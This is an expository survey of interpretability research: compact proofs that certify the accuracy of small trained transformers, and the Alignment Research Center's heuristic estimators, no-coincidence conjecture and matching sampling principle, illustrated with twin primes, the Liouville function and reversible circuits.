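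This complicates using bounds to grade interpretations. Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the network give worse bounds, because they are also shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tends to be tighter when the network's attention table is closer to a single pattern and so fits the interpretation better. In the class of proofs where this trend was clearest, it accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

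The amount of computation saved grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on versions of the task with 5, 10 and 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent, while the true accuracy was about 99.5 per cent.

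These bounds are poor estimates of accuracy. For Max-of-4, testing a thousand random inputs would typically estimate accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points. But the proof also covers inputs that nobody sampled. Because it bounds performance separately on many groups of inputs, reweighting the groups gives a guarantee for a different input distribution, even one that an adversary chose, though that guarantee may be weak.

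### Why small errors ruin the bound

The bound in the last row of the table is low because of what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless noise*. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four matrices. After they removed the leading patterns from each one, the remainders looked like random noise, and the product of the remainders was small. A proof that saves computation by not multiplying the remainders together has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

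The relevant quantity is how far this leftover product can shift attention from one token to another. On the same scale, one step in token value is worth about 7. These are the figures for the model they examined most closely:

| How the proof bounds the shift | Largest possible shift | Equivalent in token steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
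| Combine the largest differences within rows, matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values together | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the four overall sizes (Frobenius norms) together | 2,732 | about 400 |

A possible error of 400 steps rules out nothing when there are only 64 tokens. The bound of 43 is usable, but finding singular values takes more compute than the row-by-row method, which scales only linearly with the number of weights.

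Multiplying the sizes of the matrices gives the size of their product only if the direction each matrix stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next one stretches most. Unrelated matrices almost never line up like this. Worst-case bounds on sums are also loose. Ten thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 10. The worst case can grow with each layer, so a deep network can have tiny errors everywhere and still get a vacuous bound.

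Gross and colleagues also replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random numbers from the same distribution, and the largest shift then averaged 1.31. Assuming that the leftovers were random would have given an estimate off by less than a third, whereas the bound of 43 is 23 times too high. However, the true shift was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the leftovers do contain some structure. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors for larger tokens, because a large maximum more often exceeds the runner-up by a wide margin.

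Gross and colleagues argue that difficulties in proving things about a network are difficulties in understanding it, so bounds should improve as interpretability does. The copying table supports this view, since they could neither explain how the matrices behind it combine nor shorten that part of the proof. But they also speculate that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why random errors don't compound.

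ARC, which funded the work, goes further and argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between the parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and it is generally hard to show that a structure is absent. ARC therefore prefers estimates that assume no structure until someone points it out. Its estimate for the Max-of-4 network roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy. The random-matrix experiment supports ARC's view on this point, at least for errors like these.

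### Judging two rival interpretations

Proofs have been most useful for comparing interpretations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines a model for which two teams had published contradictory explanations. The model is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and is trained to identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

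Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron instead sorts rearrangements into classes, called *cosets*, according to, for example, where a particular object ends up. The first explanation treated the ReLU step, which supposedly does the multiplying, as a black box, and the second left much of the choice of weights open.

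Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that connects the two. In the simplest common case, the matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement moves these vectors onto one another. The network has neurons for every ordered pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25. The output scores then depend only on how a candidate answer relates to the correct one, not on which two rearrangements the network receives. An idealised network built this way gets either every input right or every input wrong, so a single run is enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

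The proof transfers this conclusion to the real network:

1. Use the interpretation, written as a string of labels for the neurons, to build the idealised network from the real one's weights.
2. Find how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one.
3. For each input, bound how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
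4. Count the input as correct if the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

If a label is false, the idealised network matches the real one poorly, and the difference in step 3 grows. This lowers the bound but doesn't make it invalid.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds and confirmed an accuracy of 100 per cent. Their own proof took 0.75 seconds and certified an average of 50.4 per cent. It certified at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and nothing for most of the others. When they inspected the failures, they found that their explanation did not cover every network, because many lacked some of the pairs of vectors or combined them inconsistently. Excluding these networks raised the average to 91.7 per cent.

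Their proof based on cosets certified 0 per cent for all 100 networks. The idealised coset networks did favour the right answer, but the possible difference from the real network was always larger than that answer's lead. This is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it may seem, because there is no mechanical way to translate an informal explanation into a bound. The team that proposed the new explanation also wrote both proofs, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset proof may have been harsher than necessary. They also found that each earlier team's observations about individual neurons held in all the models they examined, though those teams had missed how the neurons work together. A neuron's response to one input fits the new description exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier teams reported.

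Intervention tests had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by altering activations, and the results seemed to support it. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, the results again seemed to support the coset explanation. Passing an intervention test was therefore weak evidence for an explanation in this case. A tight bound was strong evidence, but a vacuous bound leaves the question open, since either the explanation or the proof may be at fault.

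The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common type needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one at least 100.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi view compact proofs favourably because such proofs take into account many of their criteria, which come from the philosophy of science. They found that interpretability methods often neglect one of these criteria, simplicity. Jaburi worked on both papers, so their assessment is not independent.

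### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The Max-of-4 network has no MLP, and MLPs are the hardest part of a small transformer to compress into a short proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP with 512 neurons, in a transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but confirmed it by trying every input.

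The network represents numbers as angles, using a few *frequencies* k. Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own offset angle, φ. It receives roughly cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ), applies the ReLU, and changes the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the output offset is almost exactly twice the input offset, and that the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like measuring the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons the area would be

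∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the error of each rectangle has a limit that depends only on its width and position. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons and gives one error bound that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues then add a term for the small deviations from exact doubling.

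For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main model, the bound on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the size of the integral, while the actual error was between 3 and 5 per cent. The bound is therefore not vacuous, but it is more than ten times too large. Much of the looseness arises because rectangles that are too crowded in one place partly cancel out gaps next to them, and they found no efficient way to account for this in the bound. The bound also covers only how well the MLP approximates the integral after they had set aside the linear half of the ReLU, so it doesn't certify the accuracy of the whole network.

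They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched as the interpretation requires. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of these frequencies. The median bound in those cases was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive bound.

The analysis also explained why the network is more reliable than the integral predicts for certain values of a − b. At those values, a further factor in the integral shrinks all the scores, which should make the network's answers uncertain. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons. This frequency is twice the main one and raises the score of the right answer where the main frequency fails.

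### Towards language models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task and one architecture, which is a serious obstacle to scaling. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a *crosscoder*, a tool that learns a single list of features and uses it to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. A procedure that turns any crosscoder into a proof would work for any network that has a trained crosscoder.

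The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network. If the error before layer l is at most ε, the error after it is at most

K × ε + (the new error at layer l),

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. This is compounding noise again. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.1 could grow to 8.1 before any new errors were added.

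The new error arises largely because several features affect the same neuron, and the ReLU's response to their sum differs from the sum of its responses to each. The proof computes the effect of the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the rest as error. In ordinary crosscoders for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total on average. Penalising the overlap during training raised this to 80 per cent and increased the reconstruction loss by about 20 per cent. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of a middle layer preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

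Even so, the bounds are vacuous for the whole model and informative only within a single MLP layer. The method does not yet explicitly handle the interactions in attention or in the steps that rescale activations between layers.

The transformers with certified overall accuracies thus have only thousands of weights, and the MLP that adds numbers has about 131,000. Formal guarantees for larger networks cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of pretrained transformers, for example that an attention head's most-attended tokens stay the same when the input changes slightly. Like the region-wise circuit certificates of Hadad and colleagues, its guarantees hold only near a particular input and do not bound accuracy over a whole distribution.

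## Estimating without proof: the presumption of independence

A proof has to allow for the worst way in which a network's small errors might combine, even when nothing suggests that they combine at all. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the opposite default. They treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument that connects them, and then they revise the estimate. This is the **presumption of independence**:

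E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], unless an argument connects X and Y.

Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way informally, and Terence Tao stated nearly the same rule in 2012. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that could apply the rule, accepting good arguments of this kind and rejecting spurious ones.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A heuristic estimate of how many there are up to N takes four steps:

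1. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N.
2. The same goes for x + 2.
3. Presume that the two events are independent and multiply, which gives 1/(ln N)².
4. Multiply by N to get about N/(ln N)² pairs.

The two events are obviously connected. A prime x greater than 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. A random number is not divisible by 3 with probability 2/3, but if x is a prime above 3, that probability is only 1/2 for x + 2, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. Each larger prime contributes a correction closer to 1. Together, the corrections raise the original estimate by about 32 per cent.

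The result can still be wrong in two ways, the first of which is chance. The corrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6, but there are four. If primes were scattered at random, four or more pairs would appear about 7 per cent of the time.

The other is an overlooked connection. The same four steps predict about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1 and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for luck, not for the chance that someone will later find a connection.

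Equations provide harder tests. For a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, but there are none. The estimate leaves out a formula that generates every large solution from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the same heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but mathematicians found some in 1988. The smallest has d = 422,481.

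Proving such an estimate correct would mean ruling out every connection that could make it wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a large collection of colliding balls. A proof that the balls spread out as expected would have to show that they don't organise themselves into something like life.

The simplest version of the method goes through a circuit gate by gate and treats each gate's inputs as independent. It therefore estimates the probability that an AND gate outputs 1 by multiplying the probabilities that its inputs are 1. For one small circuit with three input bits, this gives a 47 per cent chance that the final output is 1. The true figure is 25 per cent, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. An argument that accounts for the shared input should correct the estimate.

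### The Liouville function

The presumption also determines how much a few observed values should change an estimate. Winer's example for the Alignment Research Center uses the *Liouville function*, λ(i), for each number i up to 2³⁰. Its value depends on how many prime factors i has: an even count gives +1, and an odd count gives −1. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and λ(12) = −1.

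The scores of the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to −4. The mechanistic estimator would divide this total by 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and estimate the average score as about −0.000000004. A sampler that got the same total from 20 randomly drawn numbers would divide it by 20 and estimate −0.2.

Dividing by 2³⁰ follows from a general rule that Christiano and colleagues propose for sums. Each term starts with a default value. If a term turns out to be δ higher than its default, the estimated total rises by δ and the estimates of the other terms don't change. Here every default is 0.

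If the scores behave like coin tosses, guessing that their average is 0, without checking any of them, will typically be off by about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, whereas an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 numbers will typically be off by about 0.03.

The assumption still unproven when Winer wrote was that different scores are uncorrelated. He noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

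The proof settles how large the sum of the scores can be. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, there is a constant K such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ K × N^(½ + ε) for every N.

The sum therefore grows hardly faster than √N, much as it would for coin tosses. This makes 0 an excellent default for large N, although the statement gives no value for K, so we can't get an exact figure for N = 2³⁰. It also means that two scores picked at random from the whole range are almost uncorrelated, because the average of λ(i)λ(j) over all pairs is the square of the average score. Winer's assumption does follow in this limited sense.

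A bound on the sum does not imply that the individual scores are independent. The partial sums of +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceed 1, yet each value determines the next. The Liouville scores are not independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. Winer writes that learning the score of 991,332,184 would not change his guess for any other number, but it determines the score of 495,666,092. The bound also doesn't establish whether *neighbouring* scores are uncorrelated, which is the subject of a conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla.

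These connections barely affect the estimate here, since each extra score they supply changes it by only about a billionth. The rule λ(2i) = −λ(i) is also the kind of argument that ARC wants an estimator to accept when an independence assumption fails. The heuristic of treating the scores as coin tosses predicts a sum of about the right size in only two lines.

### What a coherent estimator should satisfy

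A heuristic estimator G takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). Like a proof-checker, it assesses only the arguments it is given, but it always returns an estimate, even when Π is empty.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives a simple example: estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, so an argument that computes it should raise the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90.

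Christiano and colleagues list six properties that G should have, the last two of them informal:

- **Constants.** G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- **Order and repetition.** Rearranging or repeating arguments changes nothing.
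- **Irrelevance.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on Y leaves G(Y | Π) the same.
- **Independence.** G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π) if nothing in Π connects X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Linearity alone excludes some natural candidates, such as an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but nobody can prove which. The estimator then returns ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. A more serious candidate, an early form of cumulant propagation that tracks only selected correlations, sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square.

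*Research update* adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Probability theory has an exact version of this, the law of iterated expectations, and ARC's counterpart is *iterated estimation*:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π contains all of Π′.

In the example, let Π′ be the computation for √101, and let Π also include the one for √102. Given only Π′, the estimator's guess about its own later answer should be 90.5, the same as its current answer. A companion property, *error orthogonality*, requires that an estimate of one quantity should not help to predict the error in a better-informed estimate of another:

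G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0, whenever Π contains all of Π₁ and Π₂.

Both properties are hard to use because they concern G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case for those estimates, without improving any others. The properties also don't determine what G should return for any simple quantity.

ARC therefore tried replacing the outer G with a true average over some distribution D of quantities. The estimator is *X-accurate* if

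E[ (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X ] = 0, with Y drawn from D.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, and that error multiplied by c₁ averages 2. The estimate is therefore not c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ would improve it.

### Combining arguments

Accuracy becomes a problem when combining several arguments. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several predictors, always gives an accurate combination in principle, but the weights can be infeasible to compute.

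ARC's test case is the average product of n correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables, with s₁₂ for the covariance of the first and second, and so on, it equals

s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃,

with one term for each way of pairing the variables off. The number of terms grows faster than exponentially with n, but some very large groups of terms are easy to add up. Each such partial sum is a natural argument about the total. To combine two of them, one has to know how many terms they share. *Research update* summarises a proof, from *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), that an algorithm for finding the exact weights could also solve 3SAT, a logic problem for which nobody expects a fast general method. Estimating the overlap by sampling can take exponentially many samples.

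A second test case shows accuracy conflicting with common sense. To compute the *permanent* of a square grid of numbers, multiply entries chosen so that there is one from each row and column, and add up the products for every possible choice. For the grid with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), it is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. Three independence arguments give three estimates. One uses only the row totals and gives 9, another uses only the column totals and also gives 9, and the third uses only the grand total and gives 10.125. A natural way to combine them is

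(row estimate × column estimate) ÷ (grand-total estimate) = 81 ÷ 10.125 = 8.

The result is exact partly by luck, because this grid happens to be a multiplication table and the rule is always exact for those. The rule is not accurate, in ARC's sense, over any natural distribution of grids. The regression formula for grids of random Gaussian numbers is accurate, but it can return a negative estimate for a grid with no negative entries.

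ARC concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalise unpredictable errors, but left open how to formalise them instead. Of these properties, it singles out linearity and respect for proofs as having held up over time. However, some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid argument can also make a good estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2.

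Someone who selects the arguments can make this much worse. If there are 1,000 such terms and about half are +1, revealing only the positive ones pushes the estimate up to about 500, while the true sum is near 0. This happens even though every argument is a correct proof. A statistician would ask how someone picked the terms, but a purely deductive estimator uses only the fact that they belong to the sum, so it cannot correct for the selection.

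Christiano and colleagues therefore don't demand that more arguments always help. They ask that a sound informal argument for an estimate μ should have a formal version π that holds up against any others:

G(Y | Π) ≈ μ for every Π that contains π.

The twin-prime argument is a good candidate, because any large revision to it would astonish number theorists. But ARC also describes cases in which selectively chosen arguments prevent an estimator from settling on a reasonable value in finite time. This matters for neural networks because ARC hopes to find arguments by gradient descent, and a search that rewarded low estimates of catastrophic risk could easily produce a misleading set of arguments.

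### The no-coincidence principle

The presumption of independence is only useful if its failures have discoverable causes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should be split equally between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often.

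The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that none did would be about

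(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as the one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. They have it because of their structure, and the **computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that someone could always point such structure out. More precisely, it states that there is an algorithm V, the *verifier*, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

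- For every circuit with property P, there is some π of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks P. By the same calculation, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having P. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and if the scrambling has no recognisable structure, it will have to accept many of the others too. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit that lacks P, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. That equality would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists.

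ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. In the first version, the coincidence was an ordinary circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could detect this without advice by testing a few random inputs, and many random circuits are also constant.

### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked which random networks behave enough like random functions for the same idea to apply. The answer depends on the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies. If it is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian, a very wide network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases. Otherwise, they stay correlated.

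ReLU fails this condition because its average output is 0.399 instead of zero. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation between outputs is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives similar outputs for most inputs, so a striking regularity in its outputs may need no special explanation. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes the problem, and the S-shaped function tanh meets the condition without any change.

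Dunbar and Aaronson then state the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output with all n numbers negative. As stated, this isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a network should have about one such input on average, and about 37 per cent of networks should have none. No verifier could accept all of those and also reject 99 per cent of random networks. The property would be extremely rare if it covered only half of the output numbers, so the idea still works, but the published statement needs a repair of this kind.

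Their result is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits, because the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially with network size, whereas for circuits it shrinks exponentially. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Reasons for belief and for doubt

The main evidence for the principle is its track record in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without formal rules for heuristic arguments nobody can measure how often equally convincing ones support false conclusions. Number theory may also be a favourable test case, because mathematicians tend to work where they find structure.

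Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had very obvious structure. This direct evidence is encouraging but weak, because structure can be harder to find in larger circuits.

The principle also has to allow for chance. Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten would be true for no reason. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than such a count predicts. He adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits often had property P, though he considers this very unlikely.

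The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. Someone might find a verifier that relies on clever sampling, or on advice that explains nothing, and ARC thinks this is more likely than a spurious refutation. ARC also suspects that no one can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by luck. However, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, so refuting a strong form would also count against the weak one.

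Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that suitable advice *exists*. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently recover how it works. The original program and a record of the scrambling might serve as advice, but someone who had only the scrambled version could not find them. A false conjecture would be worse for ARC. Dunbar and Aaronson note that inscrutable circuits could then be common, and that one should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC writes that it might change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

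## Setting the standard: matching random sampling at equal compute

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns a property that a circuit either has or lacks. Judging an estimate of an average also requires deciding how accurate it should be and how much compute it may use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for whether a method was good enough until November 2025, when it adopted random sampling as one. ARC's **matching sampling principle** (MSP) is the conjecture that, given suitable advice, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for about the same compute.

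### The first version

Let M be an architecture and θ its parameters, so that M_θ is one particular network. Its input x is a string of random bits, and its output is a number. M_θ may include a checker that turns each output into a 1 or a 0. It may also include a generative model that first turns the random bits into a structured input, such as a picture of an animal, so this setup also covers networks that take such inputs.

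The first version states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that the following hold for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Var is the *variance*, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. Averaging N independent runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N. With N = 1/ε², that error is ε²·Var, so the first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. For ε = 0.01, the budget is about 10,000 runs, and the permitted error is a hundredth of the outputs' standard deviation.

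The order of the clauses means that a single estimator has to work for every setting of the parameters, so anything specific to one network must come from θ or π. It also means that a single π has to work for every ε.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, and a very long π would slow that learning. It also believes that no object has non-redundant structure much larger than the object itself, since that would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

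### Stopping the advice from containing the answer

This version has a loophole, because π can be the answer itself. For the absolute-value network, π could be 0.798 written out to many more digits, and G could copy it out. Condition 3 does not clearly forbid this, because "mechanistic" has no definition that settles whether copying counts.

ARC closes the loophole with a second input, the *context* c, which G receives only after π is final. The network now computes M_θ(c, x), and G must estimate its average over x for a randomly chosen c. The idea is that an estimator with a real explanation of the network should be able to answer many questions about it. For a chess program, c might be a starting position and x the random numbers that decide between moves, so the average output would be the win rate from that position.

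The repair helps only when there are far too many contexts to list. If c has only 10 bits, a table of all the answers easily fits in π for any large network, but with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ contexts and the table won't fit.

In ARC's main statement of the MSP, the time limit, the limit on π and the word "mechanistic" stay as they were. The accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

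where E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x apply to the random input x with c held fixed.

ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c because c could be a program that M_θ runs on x. Accuracy for every c would require estimating the behaviour of even the hardest programs without any advice about them, which ARC considers too demanding.

The context c can also hold all the weights of a network, leaving θ empty. There is then nothing for π to explain, and the MSP becomes a claim about networks with random weights, which Winer calls the average-case version. Wu and colleagues have proved this version for wide MLPs with polynomial activation functions. However, AIcrowd, which runs a public contest on the problem with ARC, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper.

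### Building the explanation during training

The main version requires only that good advice π exist. ARC's second version, "train and explain", also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm takes a random *seed* s, which sets the initial weights and the choice of training data, and returns the parameters θ. For every such algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that takes the same seed and returns π in at most a constant multiple of the training time. Both sides of the accuracy condition now average over seeds as well as contexts.

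With the seed, the explaining algorithm can follow the whole of training and add to π as structure appears in the weights. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account of its research, Winer considers this necessary because finished weights could be as hard to analyse as a deliberately scrambled program. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total doubles, which ARC regards as a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano says in the comments on *returning to arc* that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

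The main version is the special case in which training and the explainer both have unlimited compute, so training can pick the worst possible parameters and the explainer can pick the most helpful advice. ARC expects that for any limit on the time or memory of training, an explainer with the same limit will be enough. This expectation is close to the bet that Christiano rates at less than even odds.

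Averaging over seeds also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the outputs are 0 or 1 with a variance of 0.25, and ε = 0.01. The permitted average squared error is then 0.000025. An estimate that is completely wrong for one training run in a million adds only 0.000001 to that average. It could therefore meet the condition and still fail for the one large model a developer trains, though a smaller ε allows fewer such failures.

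### Why the claim is only to match

ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits whose output is 0 or 1. A simple gate-by-gate calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 random runs. A random function of all 100 bits would typically have an average within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so the gap of 0.01 needs an explanation.

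Perhaps several gates share an input, which the gate-by-gate calculation overlooks. If π records this, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. That leaves 1,024 cases, and if each one's output is like the toss of a coin, an average of 0.49 is unremarkable, since the typical deviation from 0.5 is 0.016. π should then record that only ten bits matter, but not the 49 per cent, because that figure has no further explanation. G has to compute it by running the 1,024 cases.

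If the budget is too small for this, G runs as many cases as it can and uses 0.5 as the average of the rest. If it runs m different cases, its expected squared error is 0.25 × (1,024 − m)/1,024². Simple sampling draws all 100 bits at random, so it repeats some cases, and its expected squared error is about 0.25/m.

| Runs | Squared error, sampling | Squared error, mechanistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
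| 32 | 0.0078 | 0.00024 | 33 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | – |

The mechanistic estimate is always better here, but at 512 runs only by a factor of four. Constant factors in running time don't count under the MSP, so an advantage of that size counts only as a match. ARC expects such matches to be common when the budget is a substantial fraction of the compute needed to measure all of a network's unexplainable randomness. A principle that covers every network at every budget can therefore guarantee only that the mechanistic estimate matches sampling.

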